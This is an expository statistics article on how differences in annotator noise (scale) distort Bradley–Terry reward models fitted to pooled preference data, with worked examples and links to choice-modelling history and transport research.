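# Scale differences in pooled preference data and the Bradley–Terry assumption of identically distributed noise

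## Choice models, scale and the meaning of "independent and identically distributed"

Pairwise preference data record which of two items a person prefers. Psychologists in the 1920s used them to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. They are now one of the main kinds of data used to train language models. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these judgments. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good the response is. Developers then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

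Turning choices into scores requires a statistical model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores. People do not always answer the same question the same way, so the model includes random noise. In its standard form, it assumes the same amount of noise in every choice. Since the 1980s, research on consumer and travel choices has found that the amount varies with the source of the data, the form of the question, the options on offer and the person who answers.

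### Training a standard reward model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the usual recipe. Each record consists of a prompt x, the completion y_c that the annotator chose and the completion y_r that the annotator rejected. The network is ordinarily a language model with a small linear layer on top, which converts the model's internal state at the last token of the text into one number, r(x, y). The training loss for the record is

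−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the network scores the chosen completion 2.2 points above the rejected one, it has given the annotator's actual choice a probability of 0.90, and the loss is about 0.11. If it scores the chosen completion 2.2 points lower, the probability is 0.10 and the loss is 2.3. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over the dataset, most often in a single pass, because further passes risk overfitting.

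The classical Bradley–Terry model gives each item a separate free score. A reward model replaces these scores with one function of the text. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this lets it predict preferences between responses that no annotator has compared. The loss for each comparison depends only on the two responses' scores, and does not include the annotator's identity, the layout of the form or the difficulty of the comparison. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, notes that most machine-learning applications pool the model across individuals in this way, and that individual differences may matter.

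### A formula for noisy choices

Suppose that a person who compares A and B forms a momentary impression of each,

U_A = r_A + ε_A/s and U_B = r_B + ε_B/s,

and picks whichever is higher. Economists call this a random utility model. Here r_A is the systematic value of A, the part that stays the same from one occasion to the next. The errors ε_A and ε_B are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The positive number s is the scale, and it governs how strongly choices follow differences in value: the larger s is, the less the errors count.

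Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give a short derivation of what follows. The probability that U_A falls below some level u is exp(−w_A e^(−su)), with w_A = e^(s·r_A), and the same expression with w_B holds for B. Option A wins when U_A lands at some level u and U_B falls below it. One therefore multiplies the density of U_A at u by the probability that U_B is lower than u, and integrates over all u. The two exponentials combine into one of the same form, with w_A + w_B in the exponent, and the integral comes to

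P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B).

Dividing top and bottom by w_A gives

P(A over B) = σ(s(r_A − r_B)).

The upper formula is the classical form of the Bradley–Terry model, with a positive "strength" for each item. The lower formula is the reward-model version, except that it still contains s.

Hamilton and colleagues recount a rationale for the Gumbel distribution that Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, extreme-value theory leads in the most common cases to a Gumbel distribution. If it is their average, the result is a normal distribution, which gives the slightly different Thurstone–Mosteller model. The two models usually produce very similar fits, so the exact shape of the noise matters little for pairwise data, though its size is important.

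### What the scale does, and why it usually disappears

The error in U_A has a Gumbel distribution, so its variance is π²/(6s²) (TFResource, *The Multinomial Logit Model*) and its standard deviation is about 1.28/s. Writers in machine learning often call 1/s the temperature or noise level, and those in robot learning call s the rationality coefficient, β.

Choice data determine only the product s(r_A − r_B). Doubling s and halving every reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so even unlimited data from a single source with a single noise level would not separate s from the rewards. Statisticians say that s is not identified. Bierlaire makes this point in *Derivation of the logit model* for models in which utility is a weighted sum of features, where the data determine only the products of the scale and the weights. He warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified.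 Setting s = 1 is a convention that removes the ambiguity. It makes the noise the unit of measurement, so the estimated coefficients, as SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains, express effects relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors.

Other conventions are possible. Biogeme's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, part of the documentation for a program that estimates choice models, fixes the coefficient of cost at −1. Utility then comes out in Swiss francs, and the scale becomes something to estimate. Rewards for chatbot answers have no natural currency, and in that literature s tends to vanish from the page. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, for instance, describe the Bradley–Terry model as standard in RLHF and write it as σ of a plain difference in rewards, with no scale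 parameter. Lambert's loss has the same form. (Rewards also lack a natural zero. Adding a constant to all scores changes nothing, and since annotators compare only completions of the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt.)

For example, suppose people pick the better response in a pair 90% of the time when s = 1. The odds are 9 to 1, and s(r_A − r_B) is the logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Halving the scale without changing the responses halves the logarithm of the odds. The odds therefore drop to the square root of 9, which is 3 to 1, and people pick the better response only 75% of the time. Doubling the scale instead squares the odds.

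| Share choosing the better option at s = 1 | Same pair at s = 0.5 | Same pair at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 69.2% |
| 75% | 63.4% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 90.9% | 99.99% |

People choose the better option more often than the other in every cell, because scale changes only how reliably they choose it. As s approaches zero, the probability that they choose it approaches 50%, and as s grows without limit, it approaches 100%. The table also shows why a single percentage is ambiguous. A 75% share may come from a large difference in value judged noisily, or from half that difference judged at twice the scale.

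Setting s = 1 is harmless for one source with one noise level. If two groups of annotators share the same rewards, the analyst can still set the first group's scale to 1, but the second group's scale is then the ratio between the two, which is an empirical quantity. Setting it to 1 as well assumes that both groups are equally noisy, which may be false. Koyejo's slides make the same distinction in passing, noting that a free scale is acceptable within one context but that comparison across datasets requires normalisation. Variation in s across sources, people or tasks is called scale heterogeneity, while variation in the rewards themselves is called taste heterogeneity. A table of choice shares is not enough to separate the two.

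### From Thurstone to the logit

The question of unequal noise is older than the Bradley–Terry model's name. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed that each stimulus produces a fluctuating impression in the observer. He called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the "discriminal dispersion" of the stimulus. An ambiguous specimen has a large dispersion and a clear one a small dispersion. Writing S for the value of a stimulus, d for its dispersion and ρ for the correlation between the two impressions, his law reads

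S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂),

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of judgments in favour of stimulus 1. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. It has the same role as 1/s, and it can change from pair to pair.

Thurstone distinguished five cases. Case I applies the full law to one observer who judges each pair many times, and Case II extends it to a group whose members judge each pair once. Case III sets the correlation to zero and lets the dispersions differ. Case IV assumes the dispersions differ only a little, which makes the equation linear, and Case V assumes they are all equal. Thurstone wrote of Case V, "This assumption should not be made without experimental test."

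He also counted how many specimens are needed if their dispersions are not assumed equal. With n specimens there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each giving one equation. If the correlation is constant but unknown, there are 2n − 1 unknowns, so at least five specimens are needed (ten equations, nine unknowns). If the correlation is zero, four are enough. This suggests that the same kind of data that yields the values can also yield the dispersions, provided each specimen's dispersion stays the same across comparisons, though having enough equations does not guarantee good estimates.

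Thurstone's companion paper from the same year, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives the example of three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, each more ambiguous than the last. B's dispersion is one and a half times A's, and C's is one and a half times B's. B lies one A-dispersion above A in value, and C lies one B-dispersion above B. Judges would then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the gap in value between C and B is one and a half times the gap between B and A. Equal percentages therefore don't imply equal differences in quality. Thurstone thought the assumption of equal dispersions was probably safe for lifted weights, which look alike. He considered it "hardly likely" for English compositions, which of all his materials are the closest to what a reward model scores. His 1932 paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, gives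 a way to estimate the dispersions and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

The models that came to dominate kept the simplicity of Case V. Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry formula in 1928 in a study of chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The formula gives each item one number, its strength, and has no second number for ambiguity. The economist Daniel McFadden's logit model extended the approach to choices among any number of options and tied their values to measured features such as price or travel time, much as a reward model ties values to text. McFadden circulated the model in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, in November 1972, and the paper appeared in print in 1974. In *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976), he observed that people could use, or misuse, such formulas without reference to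 the theory of choice behind them.

### Four assumptions under one phrase

The logit model assumes that errors are "independent and identically distributed", or IID. In *Logit with multiple alternatives*, Bierlaire explains that the errors are independent across options and across people, and that identical distribution means one scale parameter across both. IID therefore combines several separate claims, and discussions of reward models often add another, the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

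Independence of errors across the options in one choice means that an unusually favourable impression of A has no bearing on the impression of B at the same moment. Thurstone described two ways this can fail. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes the errors positively correlated, while a very fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse by contrast, which makes them negatively correlated. With only two options, neither failure matters much by itself, because only the difference between the errors affects the choice. For normal errors with equal standard deviation d and correlation ρ, that difference has a standard deviation of d√(2(1 − ρ)), so a constant correlation changes only the scale. If the correlation is stronger for some kinds of pair than for others, however, the effect is indistinguishable from a varying scale.

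Correlated errors cause more trouble with three or more options, because they are incompatible with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. Duncan Luce made a version of this property the axiom of his theory of choice in 1959, and the logit formula follows from it. According to a University of Chicago lecture handout (2023), McFadden also showed that Luce's axioms plus a technical condition imply the extreme-value errors. In the standard counterexample, a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus is offered a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. The axiom requires the car's share to fall from a half to a third, but a sensible forecast would leave it at about a half and split the rest between the buses, because the errors for the two buses are almost the same. According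 to the manual for the statistics package Stata, only models with errors independent across the options have the property. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property quite unrealistic in many situations and proposed a model with correlated errors.

The independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences names as the key assumption of the Bradley–Terry model, is only partly relevant to scale differences. An annotator who sees two responses at a time has no third option to be influenced by, and for a person with any fixed scale s, the odds of A over B are e^(s(r_A − r_B)) whatever other options are available. A dataset can therefore satisfy the assumption for each person and still mix very different noise levels. Differences in scale violate it only indirectly, when the option set changes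 s or when an analyst averages over people whose scales differ.

The assumption that records are independent concerns the dataset as a whole. The training loss adds up one term per record, and the sum is the correct log-likelihood only if the outcomes are independent given the scores. Fang and colleagues note that statistical work commonly makes this assumption, and that it implicitly treats the selection of pairs as unrelated to the strengths of the items. Scale heterogeneity can indirectly undermine independence. Suppose that half of the annotators answer pairs of a certain kind correctly 90% of the time and the other half 75%, and that the analyst does not know which annotators are in which half. A randomly drawn annotator is right 82.5% of the time. After one correct answer, the chance that the same person gets the next such pair right is 83.2%, and after one wrong answer it is 79.3%.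 An annotator's records are therefore informative about each other, and standard errors that ignore this can be too small. The dependence would vanish if the analyst knew each person's scale and included it in the model.

Scale heterogeneity directly contradicts the remaining assumption, that the noise has equal variance in every choice. A developer can use the Bradley–Terry formula without assuming Gumbel errors. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen derivations of it, several of which don't involve random utilities. One starts from the requirement that each item's total wins contain all the information about its strength, and another starts from maximum entropy. But the restriction remains however the formula is derived, because the formula implies that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

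Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then A must beat C with odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time. But if people compare A with C at half the scale, perhaps because the two responses are so different that they are hard to compare, they will choose A only 90% of the time. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages.

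## What a pooled Bradley–Terry fit recovers when scales differ

When no set of scores can reproduce the choices in the training data, training still finds the scores with the lowest average loss. What those scores mean depends on which pairs each kind of annotator judges. To isolate the effect of scale differences, suppose that annotators agree on how good each response is and differ only in how consistently they choose. Suppose also that the developer has unlimited labels, so any remaining error comes from the model.

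### The same mix of scales on every pair

A company employs two equally large groups of annotators, a careful group with s = 3 and a hurried group with s = 1, and both groups judge every pair. Response A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than C. On a pair with a gap of 1, the careful annotators choose the better response with probability σ(3), or 95.3%, and the hurried ones with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, so the pooled share is 84.2%. A Bradley–Terry model converts this share into a difference in score by taking the log-odds, log(0.842/0.158) = 1.67. For A against C, where the gap is 2, the same steps give a pooled share of 93.9% and log-odds of 2.74. Doubling the true gap multiplies the log-odds by only 1.64.

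| True gap | Careful group (s = 3) | Hurried group (s = 1) | Pooled share | Pooled log-odds | Log-odds per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 84.2% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 2.74 | 1.37 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 5.70 | 1.14 |

The last column acts as an effective scale, and it changes with the gap, so no single value of s describes the pooled data. For very small gaps it equals the average of the two scales, because the logistic curve is almost straight near 50%. For large gaps the careful annotators make hardly any mistakes, so nearly all the errors come from the hurried group and the effective scale falls towards 1.

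These shares preserve the order of the responses, because both groups favour the better response in every pair, but not the spacing between their scores. Score differences must add up, yet the differences from A to B and from B to C are 1.67 each, for a total of 3.34, while the direct comparison of A and C gives 2.74. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that, in general, a single reward can reproduce pooled choices only if the log-odds around every triple of responses sum to zero. Here they sum to about 0.61.

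If the three pairs are equally common, the fit with the lowest loss has a score gap of 1.55 between neighbours and 3.09 between A and C. It predicts shares of 82.4% and 95.7%, while the true shares are 84.2% and 93.9%. The misfit raises the average loss from 0.3675 to 0.3693, an increase of about 0.5% that a developer would be unlikely to notice on a training curve.

The fitted scores can also get the order wrong if annotators compare only some of the pairs. Suppose they compare A with C, which is 2 worse. A fourth response, D, is 0.1 worse than A, but nobody compares D with A or C. Annotators compare D with a fifth response, E, which is 1 worse than D, and they compare E with C, which is 0.9 worse than E. The pooled log-odds put A 2.74 above C and D about 3.22 above C (1.67 + 1.54). The model therefore ranks D above A, although A is better and the majority is right on all three pairs judged.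 This happens because compression shrinks one long gap more than two short ones. Sparse comparisons are normal in this field. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that annotators typically compare each response with just one other, and the model has to link the pairs through features of the text.

### Sources that judge different pairs

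A pooled fit can more easily rank responses in the wrong order when the groups judge different pairs. Suppose the careful group compares only A with B, where A is truly better by 1, and the hurried group compares only C with B, where C is truly better by 2. The true order, from best to worst, is C, A, B. The careful group's log-odds are 3 × 1 = 3 and the hurried group's are 1 × 2 = 2. With B's score set to zero, the pooled fit gives A a score of 3 and C a score of 2, so it ranks A above C.

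This model predicts that A would beat C 73% of the time, but the hurried annotators would choose A over C only 27% of the time, and the careful ones less than 5%. A goodness-of-fit test cannot reveal the mistake, because the model reproduces both observed shares exactly.

These data cannot identify both gaps. With the hurried group's scale as the unit, there are three unknowns (the two gaps and the careful group's relative scale) but only two log-odds. Another pair judged by both groups supplies the missing information. Suppose both compare D with B, and D is worth 0.5 more. The careful annotators choose D 81.8% of the time (log-odds of 1.5), and the hurried annotators choose it 62.2% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). Each log-odds is the group's scale multiplied by the same gap, so their ratio, 3, is the ratio of the scales. Dividing the careful group's log-odds for A over B by 3 puts A 1 above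 B and, correctly, below C.

The remedy assumes that both groups value D and B alike, and it needs a pair with a nonzero gap. It can also take many labels. With a gap of 0.5, the usual large-sample formula implies that each group must judge the pair about 2,000 times to bring the standard error of the ratio down to 10% of its value. The overlap can be indirect. If the hurried group compared A with C as well as C with B, its choices would determine the gap between A and B, and the developer could compare that gap with the careful group's. Several overlapping pairs also provide a check, because one ratio should fit them all, and choice modellers have a formal test of this kind.

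Another way to identify the scale is to fix the size of the rewards. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) do this for one investor who chooses between lotteries, setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. They then estimate the noise level 1/s, which some earlier studies had fixed at 1. Also fixing the noise level at 1 would be a substantive assumption. Because expected utilities can differ by at most 1, the predicted probability could never exceed 73.1% for choosing the better lottery, or 60.7% for repeating an earlier answer. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of risky choices. If "consistent" means giving the same answer to the same question, no utility function within those limits could match that rate.

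If the utility of the best outcome were not fixed, setting s = 1 would again be a harmless convention. Chen and Liu therefore state their error bounds for the ratio of utility to noise. They keep the noise level as a separate parameter partly because dividing it out may not be valid for other kinds of data, such as ratings.

### Repeated labels from one annotator

Often the developer does not know which annotators are careful. Suppose each annotator has a scale of either 0.5 or 3, with equal probability, and all pairs have a gap of 1. Annotators with the lower scale choose the better response 62.2% of the time and those with the higher scale 95.3%, so a randomly drawn annotator does so 78.8% of the time. If two labels come from different annotators, both favour the better response with probability 0.788², or 62.0%. If they come from the same annotator, the probability is the average of 0.622²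 and 0.953², which is 64.7%. The correlation between the two labels is the difference between these probabilities divided by 0.788 × 0.212, or about 0.16. As in the earlier example of annotators with unknown accuracy, the correlation disappears once the analyst conditions on the scale. An annotator with s = 3, for example, gets both pairs right with probability 0.953², as independence requires.

The effect on standard errors depends on how many labels each annotator gives. For an average over equally sized groups of labels, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation. With 50 annotators who label 20 pairs each, the factor is about 4.1. The standard error of the pooled share is then 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 under the formula for independent labels. The 1,000 labels carry as much information as 244 independent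 ones. Recruiting more annotators would help far more than asking the same 50 people for 100 labels each, which lowers the standard error only to 2.4 points.

The standard correction is to cluster by annotator. The analyst sums the residual terms for each person and estimates the uncertainty from how much these sums vary between people. Resampling whole annotators in a bootstrap, each with all their labels, serves the same purpose. Either method widens the confidence interval without moving the estimate. In this case the estimate stays at the pooled log-odds of 1.31, while the average scale times the gap is 1.75.

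### Policies trained on compressed rewards

Distorted spacing matters most when the developer uses the rewards to train a language model. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) give the usual objective as the average reward minus γ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of responses is from the original's, and a larger γ penalizes that difference more. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/γ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. The log-odds of producing A instead of B therefore change by (r_A − r_B)/γ.

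Let γ = 1, and suppose the original model produces A and B equally often. If A is worth 2 more than B, the trained model produces A 88.1% of the time. If noisy labels halve the fitted gap to 1, it produces A only 73.1% of the time, and the KL divergence from the original model falls from 0.33 to 0.11. If the gap is halved on every prompt, a developer can compensate by halving γ. If annotators were noisier on only some prompts, no single γ works, because halving it to correct those prompts would double the effect of the reward gap on all the others.

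Aouad and colleagues explain that two linear rewards that point in the same direction lead to the same family of policies as γ varies. Two rewards that only rank all responses in the same order may lead to different families, although they give the same policy at γ = 0, where the model always gives the top response. Best-of-n sampling, in which the developer generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, also depends only on the order.

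Noisy prompts should count for less, because their evidence is weaker, when the choices are noisy because the responses are almost equally good. In that case, the small fitted gap is accurate and needs no correction. The share of correct labels alone is not enough to tell whether this is the cause of the noise. Sun and colleagues calculate that, if the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, this share depends only on the annotators' scale multiplied by the spread in quality. It is about 67.5% when the product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2.

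Caution is also reasonable while the developer is unsure which response is better, but more labels reduce this uncertainty without reducing the compression. The reply fails when the noise comes from the people judging. Suppose two answers about a medicine's dosage differ in value by as much as two answers about restaurants, but lay annotators judge dosage at half the scale. With γ = 1 and a true gap of 2, training then moves the model about a third as far on dosage as on restaurants, measured by KL divergence, although the stakes are no lower.

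Noisy labels should count for less when the developer estimates the rewards. If the scale s is known, the loss for a record becomes −log σ(s(r_A − r_B)). Near a 50–50 prediction, the slope of this loss with respect to the reward gap is roughly proportional to s, so a label with s = 0.5 has about half the influence of one with s = 1. The loss still reaches its minimum at the true gap. Some reward models try to learn these noise levels from the data. A developer who wants extra caution on certain prompts can explicitly raise γ for them instead of relying on noise from tired annotators.

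### The target of a misspecified fit

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe in general what the Bradley–Terry loss estimates when the model is wrong. They start from the true probability that annotators prefer one response to another, without assuming that scores exist. They prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the KL divergence between the true choice probability and the model's. A pair's weight is how often annotators compare it, whichever response wins. If some set of scores matches all the true probabilities, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities for essentially every pair in the data. Otherwise, it finds the closest match, as measured by this weighted average, among the models the developer allows.

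The target therefore depends on the mix of comparisons the developer collected. For the careful and hurried groups, the fitted gap between neighbouring responses is 1.55 when all three pairs are equally common, but 1.41 when A against C makes up eight comparisons in ten. Both groups have the same values and consistency in either case, and collecting more labels in the second mix leaves the gap at 1.41.

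Pukdee and colleagues also characterise the data that a Bradley–Terry model can fit exactly. For each pair, the ratio of the first response's wins to its losses against the second must equal h(first)/h(second), for some positive function h of the prompt and response. This holds if, for each prompt, one process generates the winning responses and another independently generates the losing ones. A developer can build a synthetic dataset this way with a "good" and a "bad" generator. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. Pooled data from two groups with different scales generally doesn't have the h(first)/h(second) form, even if each group's data does.

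Dong and colleagues put a lower bound on the resulting excess loss, based on the square of the sum of log-odds around each triple. Their model gives every annotator the same noise but lets utilities differ arbitrarily from person to person. Scale differences are a special case, since an annotator with scale 3 behaves like one with scale 1 whose utilities are three times as large. If such annotators agree on the order, pooling them cannot create a voting cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the sum can still be nonzero. Dong and colleagues also show that richer features need not help. Part of the excess loss comes from features too coarse to tell responses apart, and part comes from inconsistency among the pooled choices. Finer features reduce the coarseness but can expose more of the inconsistency.

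When annotators compare every pair equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average share of wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This is because each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins at the minimum of the loss, and predicted wins rise with the score. Aouad and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with the corresponding result for reward learning. If annotators differ only in scale and every pair has the same mix of annotators, the better of two responses has the higher share of wins against every opponent, so the Borda order is correct.

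Differences in taste can make a pooled fit rank one response above another that most annotators prefer. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, that 40% rank them B, C, A, and that almost nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The pooled fit therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C in the data, it would put A first.

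### When a linear reward keeps its direction

Many theoretical results concern linear rewards, in which the value of a response is a weighted sum of its features. Each annotator has a vector of weights. If everyone's noise has the same size, the vector's direction represents the annotator's tastes, and its length represents how reliably the annotator's choices follow them. Aouad and colleagues consider a pooled fit when annotators are assigned to pairs at random and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution centred on zero. They find that the fitted vector is proportional to a weighted average of the annotators' vectors, with positive weights.

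If annotators differ only in scale, their vectors all point the same way, and so does any such average. Pooling therefore preserves the direction of the reward, whatever the distribution of scales. This result depends on both random assignment and normally distributed features. Assignment was not random when some annotators compared only A with B and others only C with B. The compressed chain from A to D shows what can happen when the features are not normal. Free scores for each response are also a linear reward, but its features only indicate which response is which.

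When tastes differ as well, the pooled fit recovers the direction of the mean vector only under further restrictions. Aouad and colleagues prove that, if the features are independent and have equal variance, it is enough for the deviations perpendicular to the mean vector to be symmetric at every value of the deviation along it, a condition they call stringent. In their counterexample, half of the annotators have weights (2, −1) and half have (0, 1), so the mean is (1, 0). Applying the formula to this example shows that the pooled fit counts the annotators with the shorter vector about 46% more heavily and points roughly 13 degrees away from the mean.

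Each annotator's weight in this average is the typical variance of their choices, p(1 − p). Decisive annotators get little weight because their choices are nearly predictable. But as an annotator's vector grows, the weight falls only in proportion to 1/length, so the annotator's contribution, which is the weight multiplied by the vector, approaches a fixed nonzero size. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it infers that the most confident annotators are ignored in the limit.

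The cap is a fault if the length measures how much users care, but not if it measures how consistently they answer. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which 70% of users value an option at 1 and the rest value it at some large negative number, compared with an alternative worth 0. If that number is −10, the average utility is −2.3, yet users choose the option 51.2% of the time, and the pooled fit gives it a positive score. This calculation assumes equal noise for everyone. The minority would make exactly the same choices if they valued the option at −1 and chose with a scale of 10. The average value would then be +0.4, and the pooled fit would have the right sign. We cannot tell from choices alone whether the minority cares more or answers more consistently.

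### Learning from the direction of choices

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which ignores how large a majority is. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of errors, choosing the reward whose predicted winner matches the recorded choice as often as possible. They show that if individual utilities vary symmetrically around their mean, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so minimising errors recovers the average ranking. Where only scales differ, symmetry is unnecessary because each annotator favours the better response.

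The method recovers the direction of a linear reward but not its length, so a developer must choose γ again. It needs a continuous spread of pairs, including many near-ties, to identify the direction. Its error falls with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a method with the usual square-root rate. Its loss counts errors and so has no useful gradient. The experiments therefore use a smooth approximation that becomes steeper during training. The estimator does not help when annotators with different scales judge separate pairs, because knowing that A beats B and C beats B is not enough to rank A against C.

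To test it, Aouad and colleagues built a simulated population. They chose 200 "digital twins", profiles based on real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and had GPT-4o-mini state how likely each persona was to prefer either response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a linear reward to each persona and treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth. They then drew 4,000 users from this population, with repetition, and sampled choices on five pairs from each. (The paper gives the training size for its main result as 200,000, which this design does not produce.)

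The ordinary fit pointed 63 degrees away from the true average and the sign estimator 42 degrees. The ordinary fit disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of pairs and the sign estimator on 8.2%, which is 29% fewer. When the variance of individual utilities was twelve times higher, the figures were 18.2% and 11.2%. A rival method that sorts users into groups and fits a reward to each did better than the ordinary fit with two groups but got worse with three or five.

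These results favour the sign estimator, but they are indirect evidence about human annotators because one language model simulated all 200 people. The personas' vectors also differ in both direction and length, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from differences in scale.

Sun and colleagues likewise argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Their theory assumes that an annotator's chance of labelling a pair correctly rises with the true gap between the responses, along the same curve for every pair. This holds for the careful and hurried groups when both judge every pair, but not when each group judges its own pairs. As an alternative to Bradley–Terry training, they label each response in a comparison "won" or "lost", train an ordinary classifier on the individual responses, and use its log-odds as the reward.

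The classifier estimates how often a response wins against a random opponent, which is again the Borda count's criterion, so this method uses more than the direction of the majority. It also repeats the error of scoring A above C, because A wins 95.3% of its comparisons, all of which careful annotators judged, while C wins 88.1% of its own.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 training runs with six base language models and two Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used an existing reward model to simulate the annotator and supply the true scores. They set the simulated annotator's scale at six levels from 0.5 to 10, which made between 5% and 38% of the labels wrong. They trained small neural networks with the Bradley–Terry loss, and both neural networks and decision trees as classifiers, on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated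 500 responses and recorded the true score of the one the trained model ranked highest.

The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Each run appears to use a single scale. If so, the simulated choices follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the classifiers' advantage on noisy labels must come from something other than scale differences, such as how the networks learn from limited data. Selecting the best of 500 responses also depends only on their order, so it would not reveal distorted spacing between their scores, which changes a policy trained under a KL penalty.

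## Survey choices combined with market behaviour

By the late 1980s, transport researchers were already working with two sources of data that differed in noise. Revealed preferences are the choices people make in real markets, such as driving to work instead of taking the train. Stated preferences are the choices they make between hypothetical options in a survey. In a survey, researchers can vary fares and journey times independently and ask about services that do not exist yet, but respondents do not have to act on their answers. Researchers wanted to combine this control with the realism of market data.

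Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, explain that one usually expects less noise in survey data, because a survey can isolate a choice from influences the researcher doesn't control. Survey coefficients are then too large for forecasting real behaviour, even if their ratios are right. Suppose a fare cut raises the train's share from 50% to 75% in a survey. If real choices have half the scale, the real share rises only to 63%.

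Takayuki Morikawa combined the two kinds of data in his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1989, and he and Moshe Ben-Akiva published a general procedure in 1990. They maximised one joint likelihood for both sources and estimated the ratio of the scales along with the coefficients. Bradley and Daly moved the method from probit to logit models in 1991 and obtained almost identical results on Morikawa's Dutch data. David Hensher and Bradley presented the approach to marketing researchers in 1993. In Bradley and Daly's notation, the utilities in the two sources are

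U₁ = βX₁ + αY + ε₁ and U₂ = βX₂ + γZ + ε₂.

The coefficients β apply to attributes that both sources contain, while α and γ capture effects specific to one source. Multiplying U₂ by θ, where θ² = var(ε₁)/var(ε₂), gives the errors equal variance, so θ is the scale of source 2 relative to source 1. Bradley and Daly estimated θ with existing software for nested logit models, which group options into branches. They put the options of one source in artificial branches whose coefficient acted as θ. The later working paper *Combining RP and SP data* deals with biases in this "trick" and contrasts it with a more flexible model. A model trained by gradient descent does not need the trick, because θ can be added as another parameter.

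Hensher and Louviere (1998), in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, used 672 observations of actual commuting choices and 2,016 survey choices among car, bus, train and proposed new services, all from commuters in six Australian capital cities. They estimated a scale ratio of 0.475. Their coefficients imply that the actual choices were noisier, with errors about 2.1 times as large as those in the survey choices.

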